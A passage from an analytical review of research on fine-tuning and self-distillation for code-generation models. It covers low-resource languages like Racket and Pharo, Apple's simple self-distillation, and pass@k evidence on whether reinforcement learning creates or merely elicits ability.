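| Code Llama 70B | 23.2 → 29.3 | 21.9 → 33.1 | 23.0 → 28.5 | 41.9 → 44.5 | 41.7 → 44.9 |

All 20 scores rose. For the 15B model, the gain is about three and a half standard errors in OCaml, nearly three in Julia and a little over two in Racket, by the cautious measure used for StarCoder. The scores after fine-tuning are somewhat inflated because the team tested each model after every pass over the data and reported the best result. In one of its other runs, the score varied by more than 4 points between passes, so a good part of the Lua gains of 3 to 6 points could come from reporting the best pass.

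StarCoderBase-15B generated all the training programs, including those for the larger models. It solves 11.8% of the Racket problems, yet the 70B model trained on its programs solves 33.1%. If the larger model had only learned to imitate the smaller one, it should have become worse. The 70B model probably learned how to write Racket from the examples and relied on its pretraining to solve the problems.

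With CodeM, about half the improvement seemed to come from practice in answering requests. A control experiment makes a similar explanation less likely here. Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model on the original Python functions, which have the same layout as the translations. Its Python score went from 15.1% to 15.0% at the best of seven passes. If the gains in the rarer languages came from learning to turn a description into a single function, Python should have improved too, unless the model had already mastered that layout in Python but not in those languages.

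The team's explanation is that the 1B model had already trained on this Python three times, while the translations were new to it. A result for StarCoder2 fits this explanation less well. Its pretraining data already included the MultiPL-T programs, but fine-tuning on the Racket set still raised its Racket score from 22.4% to 29.7%. That gain is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the programs can help a model that has seen them before.

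### How much Racket the model already knew

StarCoderBase-15B is the best case for testing whether the model already had the ability, because it trained on programs it had written itself. Cassano and colleagues measured how often it could produce them by having it make 50 attempts at each of 1,000 of the Python functions, with and without the Python code in the prompt. They counted the functions for which at least one attempt passed.

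| Language | Description only (%) | Description and Python code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 51.4 | 68.5 |
| Racket | 34.7 | 56.8 |
| OCaml | 26.1 | 23.9 |

Given only a description, the model could write a working Racket function for about a third of the problems if it had 50 tries. On one benchmark problem, checking whether a string's length is a prime number, the model succeeded in 2 of 200 attempts in OCaml before fine-tuning and 95% of the time afterwards. In cases like this, fine-tuning made a rare success common, as one would expect from elicitation.

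MultiPL-T mixes elicitation with teaching, because its training data also contained information that the model did not have. Adding the Python code raised the Racket figure by 22 points, so for many functions the model found a working version only because a programmer had already solved the problem in Python. The training example leaves the Python out, so the model learns to go straight from the description to a program it might not have reached from the description alone. The compilers also supplied correct first lines and types, and running the tests showed which attempts worked.

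The proportions seem to differ by language. In OCaml, the Python code made no clear difference, since a gap of 2.2 points is within the noise. Giving the model the solution in Python did not help, which suggests that its difficulty was with OCaml itself.

### What the tests add

To find out how much the tests mattered, Cassano and colleagues also fine-tuned on Racket translations that nobody had checked.

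| Model | Before | Unchecked translations | Tested translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 1B | 4.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| StarCoderBase 15B | 11.8 | 11.6 | 21.0 |

The 15B model's gain disappeared entirely. Training on its own unchecked programs did not reduce its mistakes, because the training set included those mistakes along with its successes. The 1B model still improved, presumably because even a larger model's unchecked programs were better than its own.

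The same comparison provides evidence on the effect of training on wrong code. Even with the Python code in the prompt, 43% of the sampled functions had no working Racket translation among 50 attempts, so a large share of the unchecked set must have been wrong. Training on that set lowered the 15B model's score by only 0.2 points, so the wrong programs kept the training from helping but did not measurably harm the model's Racket.

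In a smaller trial, the team showed the 15B model five handwritten Racket functions and asked for five more. At least three of the model's functions had bugs. One treated a digit's character code as its numeric value, and another called a function that doesn't exist.

### Narrower, less idiomatic code

Every MultiPL-T example and every MultiPL-E problem is a single function that depends only on standard libraries. A model could therefore get worse at working with surrounding code without any change in its benchmark score. To check, the team wrote 14 new problems in which the solution has to use types, helper functions or outside libraries that the prompt sets up. Fine-tuning raised the 15B model's score from 28.4% to 41.3% in Racket and slightly in Lua, but lowered it from 50.6% to 42.9% in OCaml.

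Cassano and colleagues suggest that the OCaml model may have overfitted to isolated functions. But the test had only 14 problems, so the drop is about one problem. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 11 problems, the Lua score also fell, from 62% to 58%. The test is too small to settle whether the training harmed the models in this way.

Programs translated from Python might also read like Python. Two experienced Racket teachers graded 70 programs by the 1B model, half from before fine-tuning and half from after, without knowing which were which. Their 15-point scheme took off marks for faults such as needlessly long lines, or a loop where Racket programmers would use recursion. The average grade fell from 89.5% to 85.2% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model used more nested if-expressions and more loops, as one would in Python. Its program got the lower grade on 17 problems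 and the higher grade on 8, and a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in nine. The decline is plausible but small, and pass@1 could not have shown it because all 70 programs had passed their tests.

The team tested each fine-tuned model only in the language it had been fine-tuned on. A footnote in the early version says the models probably "now perform poorly on other languages". MultiPL-T shows that good data can improve a model's performance in a rare language, but it provides no evidence on whether fine-tuning on 40,000 Racket functions makes a model worse at Python. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction and found that fine-tuning the same 15B model on Java or Python improved its performance in Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript.

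### The same programs and models that already follow instructions

Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned base models. In *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on the R and Racket programs from Cassano and colleagues. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, with two solved examples in the prompt. Each cell gives pass@1 for the plain model, the model with two examples, and the fine-tuned model.

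| Model | R | Racket |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | 13.9 / 14.1 / 16.7 | 7.0 / 8.4 / 18.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 29.6 / 30.9 / 26.4 | 20.4 / 24.6 / 31.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 30.2 / 38.3 / 25.3 | 32.5 / 36.2 / 28.0 |
| Code Llama 7B | 13.9 / 14.6 / 14.6 | 11.2 / 12.7 / 22.0 |
| Code Llama 13B | 15.2 / 19.7 / 16.6 | 14.8 / 13.9 / 22.3 |

In Racket, fine-tuning added 7 to 11 points to the four smaller models, far more than the examples did. With the 33B model, two examples raised the scores in both languages, while fine-tuning lowered them. Giagnorio and colleagues call these drops statistically significant, but they counted each of 50 attempts at each problem as a separate observation. If the choice of problems also counts as a source of error, each drop is only about one standard error. Scores fell in both languages, and did so again when the team added a round of translation training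 first, which makes a real loss more likely.

Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that 40,000 programs are too few to update such a large model properly. That can't be the full explanation, because Cassano and colleagues used nearly the same Racket programs on the base version of DeepSeek Coder 33B and raised its score from 23.3% to 36.6%. The instruction-tuned version started 9 points higher, so its developers' training may already have brought out much of the ability that the programs could. Further training on a weaker model's work might then have done more harm than good. The two teams also used different training settings, which could account for part of the difference.

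With two examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned 33B model scored 36.2% in Racket, almost exactly what the base model scored after fine-tuning on 40,000 programs. Two short functions can't teach much Racket, so most of what fine-tuning added at this size was probably ability the model already had. The 1B result is harder to interpret because the prompt barely helped. The model may not have known enough Racket, or it may have been too weak to use the examples.

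One R problem asks for a function that rescales a list of numbers to run from 0 to 1. The 33B model used the right method but returned a vector, R's basic sequence type, instead of the required list. After seeing two functions translated from Python to R, it returned a list. Both fine-tuned versions got the problem wrong.

### When syntax errors turn into wrong answers

Newer models start with higher scores. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) reports pass@1 scores above 50% for most of the low-resource languages it tested. Fine-tuning on tested programs can still help smaller models. *Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on fewer than 1,000 Julia programs that had passed tests, which raised its MultiPL-E score from 44.0% to 57.9%. The paper's text also gives a starting score of 28.3%, so the size of the gain is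 uncertain.

The error counts show where the gain came from. Before fine-tuning, 45.9% of the model's Julia programs had syntax or compilation errors, and afterwards only 0.6% did. But the share that ran and returned a wrong result rose from 2.5% to 27.7%, and crashes rose from 7.5% to 13.8%. On balance, less than a third of the programs that used to fail on syntax became correct. So syntax errors had hidden the model's ability to solve some of these problems, but it could not solve most of them even with valid syntax. The wrong results may come from Julia's own rules, such as counting list positions from 1 instead of 0, or from a faulty algorithm, and the counts don't separate the two.

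Samaraweera and colleagues describe a method in which the model repairs its own programs until they pass. According to their section on data, however, Claude Code or a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model wrote the solutions, so the training could add knowledge that Qwen3 lacked. It clearly did so in Ballerina, a language for cloud services almost absent from pretraining, where the score rose from 4.4% to 56.0%. Cassano and colleagues had doubted that MultiPL-T would work for such languages, because the model being trained has to write the first correct programs itself. Having larger models write them removes that obstacle. Qwen3 must have learned most of its Ballerina syntax from the new examples, but there were fewer than 1,000 of them, which is hardly enough to teach it to program.

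### Scraped code that did help: Pharo

Scraped code can be useful for a rare language. Pharo, a descendant of Smalltalk, has only about 2,000 public repositories on GitHub. Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, collected 387,159 short pieces of Pharo code from 415 of these repositories. They had no tests for this code, but they discarded every repository that would not load in a recent version of Pharo. Joel, Wu and Fard (2024), in a survey of work on rare and specialised languages, describe a similar benefit in Kotlin, where training on carefully filtered scraped code reduced syntax errors.

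Kier and colleagues wanted a tool that completes code as a programmer types, so they trained and tested the models on filling gaps. During continued pretraining, the first stage, most gaps were complete units of syntax, 3 to 10 tokens long. During fine-tuning, the second stage, most gaps began at a random point and ran to the end of the statement, which is closer to what happens when someone pauses while typing. Both stages used LoRA. The table shows the percentage of completed programs that passed their tests on a Pharo version of HumanEval, for the starting model and after each stage.

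| Model | Gap is a complete unit | Gap starts at a random point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 32.5 / 61.1 / 62.2 | 18.1 / 13.9 / 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 29.8 / 79.2 / 78.7 | 12.0 / 21.2 / 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 71.5 / 84.2 / 83.7 | 44.5 / 25.3 / 51.8 |
| Mellum 4B | 59.4 / 72.8 / 69.8 | 35.0 / 33.1 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71.1 / 89.1 / 89.0 | 45.2 / 27.7 / 52.8 |

After both stages, every model did better on both kinds of gap. The results may differ from those for the scraped Lua and OCaml because the code was filtered, or because filling in a few tokens is easier than writing a whole function. Qwen2.5-Coder may also have already been trained on less of this code than StarCoderBase had been on The Stack, though its developers collected data until February 2024 and could have included many of the same repositories.

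After the first stage, the results depended heavily on the form of the exercise. The 7B model was 18 points better at filling complete units but almost 18 points worse at filling gaps that start at a random point. This was probably a change in when the model stopped, because it can't have gained and lost that much knowledge of Pharo at the same time. It had likely learned to stop after one short unit, which is wrong when the gap runs to the end of the statement. The second stage corrected this and kept the gain on complete units.

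Some of the overall improvement probably has the same source. The 1.5B model scored below the 0.5B model before fine-tuning and far above it afterwards, which suggests that its low initial score was not due only to a lack of Pharo knowledge. On a second benchmark, built from real changes to Pharo projects, Kier and colleagues found that the starting models often kept generating text past the end of the gap they were meant to fill. Trimming the extra text narrowed the difference between them and the fine-tuned models.

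Syntax errors caused 65.6% of the starting models' failures on the tests, and fine-tuning reduced these errors by a third on average. One problem required a parenthesized expression that fetches an item from a list. The starting models left out the opening parenthesis or changed the order of evaluation, while the fine-tuned 7B model wrote the expression correctly in all 20 attempts.

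## A model trained on its own unchecked programs

Cassano and colleagues found that training StarCoderBase-15B on its own Racket translations helped only when they kept just the programs that passed tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) later got a large gain from unchecked programs in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competition problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without running them or comparing them with correct answers. They call the method simple self-distillation.

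### One solution to each problem

Zhang and colleagues took the problem statements from a public collection and removed duplicates, leaving 10,168 problems. They discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the model on the rest with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The table shows the models' scores on LiveCodeBench before and after training, as percentages. LiveCodeBench collects competition problems by publication date. Version 6 has 131 problems from February to May 2025, and version 5 has 374 slightly older ones. The models labelled "Thinking" write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

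| Model | Version 6, pass@1 | Version 6, pass@5 | Version 5, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
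| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 70.7 |

All six models improved. The largest gain in pass@1, 12.9 points for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, is about two standard errors by the cautious measure used for StarCoder. On the larger version 5, the same model gained 8.5 points and Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 11.4, the latter about three standard errors. The gains of less than a point could be noise.

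For the four Qwen models, pass@5 on version 6 rose more than pass@1. On the hard problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 18.3% to 33.6% at pass@1 and from 31.1% to 54.1% at pass@5. If training had only made the model repeat the answers it already gave most often, pass@5 should have risen less than pass@1, because the five attempts would have become more alike.

### Why one temperature cannot suit every token

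Before choosing a token, the sampling software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and one above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.

Zhang and colleagues argue that code has two kinds of position that need different sampling temperatures. At a lock, only one token is right in context. After "if n ==", for example, the program usually needs one particular value, but the model gives many wrong tokens a little probability. At a fork, several continuations are reasonable. A function might begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, and each leads to a different solution.

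Suppose a program has ten locks and one fork. At each lock, the right token has probability 0.9, and ten wrong tokens have probability 0.01 each. At the fork, the model gives probability 0.8 to an approach that is too slow for this problem and 0.2 to one that works.

| Temperature | Working approach at the fork | Right token at each lock | Whole program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 99.9% | 5.8% |
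| 0.75 | 13.6% | 97.6% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 48.7% | 0.02% |

At a low temperature, the model rarely picks a wrong token at the locks, but it almost always picks the slow approach. Raising the temperature makes the working approach more likely, but also leads to many more wrong tokens at the locks. The success rate peaks at about 11%, at a temperature near 0.75. If the wrong tokens at the locks were removed, a temperature of 2 would give a success rate of 33%.

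Most sampling software also truncates the set of tokens it samples from. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Truncation removes much of the tail, but it applies the same rule at every position, even though a token with a 5% probability may be a good choice at a fork and a mistake at a lock.

Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct to test whether better sampling settings would have been enough. Its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained model scored 11.8 points above the original's best result. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the margin was only 1.1 points, about half of its already small gain.

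### How the training changes locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues sampled Qwen3-30B-Instruct's training solutions at a temperature of 1.6, with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.8. At a lock, the top-k and top-p limits leave few tokens to sample from, so wrong tokens seldom appear in the training text and the model learns to give them less probability. At a fork, the limits leave several tokens, and the high temperature makes them appear in more equal numbers.

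The team tested this account on a toy problem with known probabilities, in which a successful path must pass one fork and three locks. Training raised the probability of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8% and left five options open at the fork. The best temperature for generating answers rose from 0.64 to 2.09, and the success rate at that temperature rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. Qwen3-30B-Instruct changed similarly. After training, it gave less probability to unlikely tokens, and raising the temperature let more alternatives through the truncation than before.

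The method depends on those sampling settings. If the model generates text at a temperature of 1 without truncation, each token appears in the training data exactly as often, on average, as the model already predicts. The average training step is then zero:

Σᵥ p(v) ∇log p(v) = ∇ Σᵥ p(v) = 0

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the model's parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the rate of change of their sum is 0.

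A different temperature or truncation upsets this balance. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss at each position then has three parts:

- The first is −log K, where K is the total probability that the model gives to the tokens that survived truncation. It falls as the model moves probability out of the tail.
- The second depends on how evenly the model divides its probability among the surviving tokens. When the training temperature is above 1, this part falls as the division becomes more even.
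- The third grows when the model's preferences among the surviving tokens drift away from those of the original model.

Only the first part matters at a strict lock, where a single token survives and there is nothing to divide, while all three parts matter at a fork. None of them depends on whether the finished program is correct.

### Training on text that is mostly not code

If the loss doesn't depend on correctness, the method should still work on very bad programs. To test this, Zhang and colleagues sampled new training solutions from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 and without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. One began with 12 lines of sensible Python and then turned into a mix of several human languages. The team kept all the outputs and trained on them as before.

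The model still improved, from 42.4% to 48.1% at pass@1 and from 53.5% to 64.0% at pass@5. The improved scores are probably too high, because they are the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and sampling temperature, all scored on the same 131 problems. The pass@1 gain is less than one standard error. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, and the good results clustered at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.1, so a single lucky run can't explain them.

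A training set can therefore raise a model's score even when most of its examples are not programs. About 37% of the outputs contained code, and some of it may have been correct. But if correct solutions were the main source of the improvement, removing most of them should have removed most of the gain. Nearly half of the gain in pass@1 and more than half in pass@5 remained.

The result fits less well with the theory of locks and forks than the paper suggests. The paper's analysis implies that without truncation, a model that learned the training text perfectly would behave just like the original at a higher temperature. But changing the original's temperature had barely helped. The model may have learned the flattened probabilities only partly, in a way that happened to help. The sampling settings may also have contributed, since the trained model generated its answers with a top-p of 0.95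 and the original with 0.8.

The stress test does not show that bad code from elsewhere is harmless. The gibberish was sampled from a more even version of the model's own probabilities, so its preferred tokens were still the most common at each position. Training on someone else's faulty code can raise the probability of tokens that the model would rarely have chosen. LiveCodeBench would also miss the kinds of fault that DeepSeek-Coder picked up in the experiment by Improta and colleagues, because it tests only for the right output.

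### Effects on other tasks

The instruct models' training prompts all asked for Python solutions to competition problems, so this training also used only one language. Zhang and colleagues tested five of the six models on other tasks, including competition mathematics (AIME), predicting a program's input or output (CRUX-Eval), and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, Shell | CRUX-Eval, input | CRUX-Eval, output | MMLU |
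|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 0.3 | 65.2 → 67.1 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 33.9 → 38.8 | 5.9 → 10.1 | 68.4 → 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 44.6 → 43.3 | 87.8 → 88.4 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 85.5 → 86.8 | 77.6 → 77.6 | 70.6 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 76.7 → 77.7 | 86.0 → 87.2 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 43.0 → 52.4 | 39.5 → 49.6 | 68.7 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 58.5 → 58.1 | 95.1 → 94.5 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 90.3 → 91.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 | 80.2 → 80.1 |
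| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 80.5 → 80.1 | 94.5 → 95.1 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 94.4 → 92.5 | 92.4 → 91.6 | 78.7 → 78.4 |

Neither 30B model's scores changed by more than 2 points. This is expected, since training a model on its own output changes it less than training it on text from other sources.

The smaller models changed more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost almost 16 points in Shell, the command language of Unix systems. The loss is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the paper doesn't explain it. Llama's AIME scores dropped because the format of its answers changed. Zhang and colleagues read the answers and found that the model often wrote a block of code and never gave the number the question asked for.

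Some of the gains may also come from learning the expected answer format. Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved by about 10 points on both halves of CRUX-Eval, but before fine-tuning it had scored about half as high as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family. Probably the thinking model could already do the task but was failing to give its answers in the expected format.

### When unfiltered output did not help

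A month after the Apple study, Lee and Liang (2026) at Stanford reported the opposite result for code in *Self-Verified Distillation*. They had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answer about 9,000 programming questions and trained it on the unfiltered answers. They then tried having the model check its answers before training, without tests to run or correct answers to consult. In one check, the model was given only an answer, guessed the question, and compared its guess with the real one. In two others, it looked for errors and judged whether the solution was complete. In the strictest version, the model wrote eight solutions per question and repeated each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

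| Training data | LiveCodeBench version 2 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.6 | 45.1 | 37.5 |
| Unfiltered answers | 68.7 | 43.0 | 36.4 |
| Answers that passed the strictest checks | 76.4 | 49.0 | 41.9 |

Lee and Liang used version 2 to choose which checkpoint to keep, so their other two scores don't have the selection problem of Apple's stress test. All three scores fell with unfiltered answers, but the drops are small enough that they could be noise. The study is stronger evidence that unfiltered output doesn't always help than that it does harm. In mathematics and science, unfiltered answers raised the scores, for example from 50.8% to 56.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

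The sampling settings may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which removes less of the tail than most of Apple's settings. A temperature below 1 also reverses the second part of the loss, so the model loses variety at forks. This can't be the whole explanation, because Apple's Llama also trained on text sampled at 0.8 and improved slightly. Lee and Liang also trained more intensively, with a learning rate four times as high and more and larger steps.

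Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried simple self-distillation on longer tasks in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. In these tasks, a model works through a software project and repairs a reported problem. Qwen3.5-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, rose from 44.2% to 47.0%, while reinforcement learning reached 48.0%. The gain from self-distillation is within the noise. The experiment is also a poor test of Apple's method, because the team sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and the average training step should be zero in that case.

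Two other experiments suggest that making a model more confident in its own choices has limited value. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model gained 1.8 points by learning from the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, set to a temperature of 0.8. It gained 6.9 points with a teacher that the paper calls the model's "future self". The model that learned from its own copy also began to repeat lines, which at one point made up 24% of its output. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used reinforcement learning with the model's own certainty as the reward, and one version's pass@1 fell from 16% to 10% on its training problems. A reward for certainty applies at forks as well as locks, which may be why it does harm where Apple's method, with a single round of sampling at a high temperature, did not.

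### Whether the ability was already there

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong code models contain latent capability that their method brings out. They argue that because no person, stronger model or test supplied any solutions, whatever the model used to solve more problems must have been in it already.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality supports part of this argument:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

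M is some fact about the world, X is everything that went into a computation, and Y is what came out. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model therefore can't learn the name of an unfamiliar library function from its own output, except by a lucky guess that it can't recognise as correct. But *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that more computation can improve access to information that is already there. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet someone who knows only the rules plays badly. So the theorem shows that the model can't gain new facts this way, but it does not prove that the model could already solve the problems.

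The training also had inputs other than the solutions. The 10,168 problem statements steered the model toward a kind of work but didn't show it how to do that work. People chose the temperatures and the truncation, and Zhang and colleagues searched for good settings on LiveCodeBench version 6 itself, so some information about the test reached the model that way. Choosing one of 100 combinations conveys at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, about as much as one typed character. That much information can inflate a score but is too little to specify an algorithm.

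The pass@k scores are more direct evidence. After training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of the problems on the first try, while the original had solved 53.5% within five tries. On the hard problems, the figures are 33.6% and 31.1%. Much of the gain in pass@1 could therefore come from solutions that the original model already found occasionally. It is less clear whether this explains the trained model's 54.1% at pass@5 on hard problems, which includes problems that the original did not solve in five tries. The original might have solved them in 50 or 100 tries, but the team took only ten samples per problem.

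Llama's results fit the same explanation. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), a theoretical study of training without outside feedback, ties success to coverage, meaning the starting model must already assign enough probability to good answers. Llama solved none of the hard problems at pass@1 before training and only 1.6% afterwards.

Lee and Liang compared two ways of improving the 4B model's mathematics. Training it on answers that passed its own checks raised its score on the 2026 AIME from 59.3% to 69.3%, with one call to the model per problem. The original model scored 68.0% when it wrote up to eight answers to each problem and applied the same checks before choosing one, which took up to 168 calls per problem. Since the original model could nearly match the trained one, training mostly reduced the number of calls needed to use an existing ability.

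Light and colleagues present a possible counterexample. Their main method trains a model on its own written explanations of what went right or wrong in each attempt. They applied it separately to single tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, and the success rate rose to 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. But a model that succeeds 1.75% of the time will still fail 64 times in a row about one time in three, so the original may already have had the same small chance of success. The explanations also drew on test results, which come from outside the model.

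## Reinforcement learning on code: more reliable answers or newly solvable problems

Apple's self-distillation study trained models on programs that nobody had run. Reinforcement learning on code scores each program with tests, which provide information from outside the model. This training could therefore add abilities as well as bring out existing ones.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. If training makes new problems solvable, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both versions get. If it only makes rare successes common, the starting model should catch up as attempts increase.

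### Many attempts before and after training

For code, Yue and colleagues tested two public models, Code-R1 and DeepCoder-14B, on 279 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025. They also tested Code-R1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Code-R1 started as an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B started as a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model.

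The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the models they started from caught up or overtook them as k grew. The paper plots these results without listing the values, but for 51 of the LiveCodeBench problems it lists which ones each version of the 7B model solved at least once. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. They had 19 in common, so the trained model gained one problem and lost four. That difference could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, but the single gain is better evidence that training made few new problems solvable.

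The paper gives full numbers for mathematics. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 others. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
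| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell slightly. The 5-point drop on new problems is a little over two standard errors, using the same cautious estimate as for StarCoder. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems.

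The team also measured how likely the starting model was to produce the trained model's answers. On the two problems they checked, these answers resembled the ones the starting model was most likely to give. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning beat its starting model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not extend what the starting model can do, but that imitating a stronger model can.

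### Why the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and B in 0.1%.

| Attempts | Before: A | Before: B | Before: average | After: A | After: B | After: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 10% | 46% | 100% | 0.5% | 50% |
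| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 10% | 55% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the starting model does better from seven attempts onward. The starting model could already solve both problems. Training made it reliable on A but removed most of its chance of solving B.

In theory, training need not sacrifice B. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

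q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the starting model's probability of answer y to problem x, q is the trained model's, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 for any other, this formula multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. A factor of 21 would raise A from 30% to 90% and B from 2% to 30%, and the curves would not cross. A problem would stay unsolved only if the starting model had no chance of solving it.

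Practical training falls short of this ideal. Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. With eight attempts per group, 85% of the groups for B would contain no correct program, so the model would learn nothing about B from them. Every update for A also changes weights that the model uses for B.

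A crossing also reflects only an average across problems, so it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from training. A model that learned to solve three new problems but could no longer solve ten old ones would produce the same kind of curve.

### How solid the crossings are

Lucky guesses at large k are a bigger problem in mathematics, where the answer is often a single number, than in code, where a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the model's success at the values of k tested, though they could matter at much larger values.

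A more serious objection is that the crossings may reflect chance in the choice of problems. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared trained and starting models problem by problem and calculated one error band for the whole curve. A crossing counted only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence in mathematics, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one model met this standard, and only narrowly.

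The token limit alone could change the result. Starting models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that hits the limit before finishing counts as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, the model DeepScaleR showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang then used the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 new competition math problems. Two 1.5B models did fall behind their starting model at some point between 11 and 63 attempts, and were about 2 points behind at 128 attempts. Two 7B models showed no clear loss.

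The losses came from a small group of problems. Each of the trained 1.5B models failed all 128 attempts on 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once. By Yang's totals, they also solved 11 or 12 that the starting model had not. Some of these changes are chance, since a problem with a 1% success rate goes unsolved in 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. But in a related test, 13 of 22 lost problems stayed unsolved after 4,352 attempts. The trained model usually kept giving the same wrong answer. Training could also affect equally hard problems in opposite ways. The starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the models solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none.

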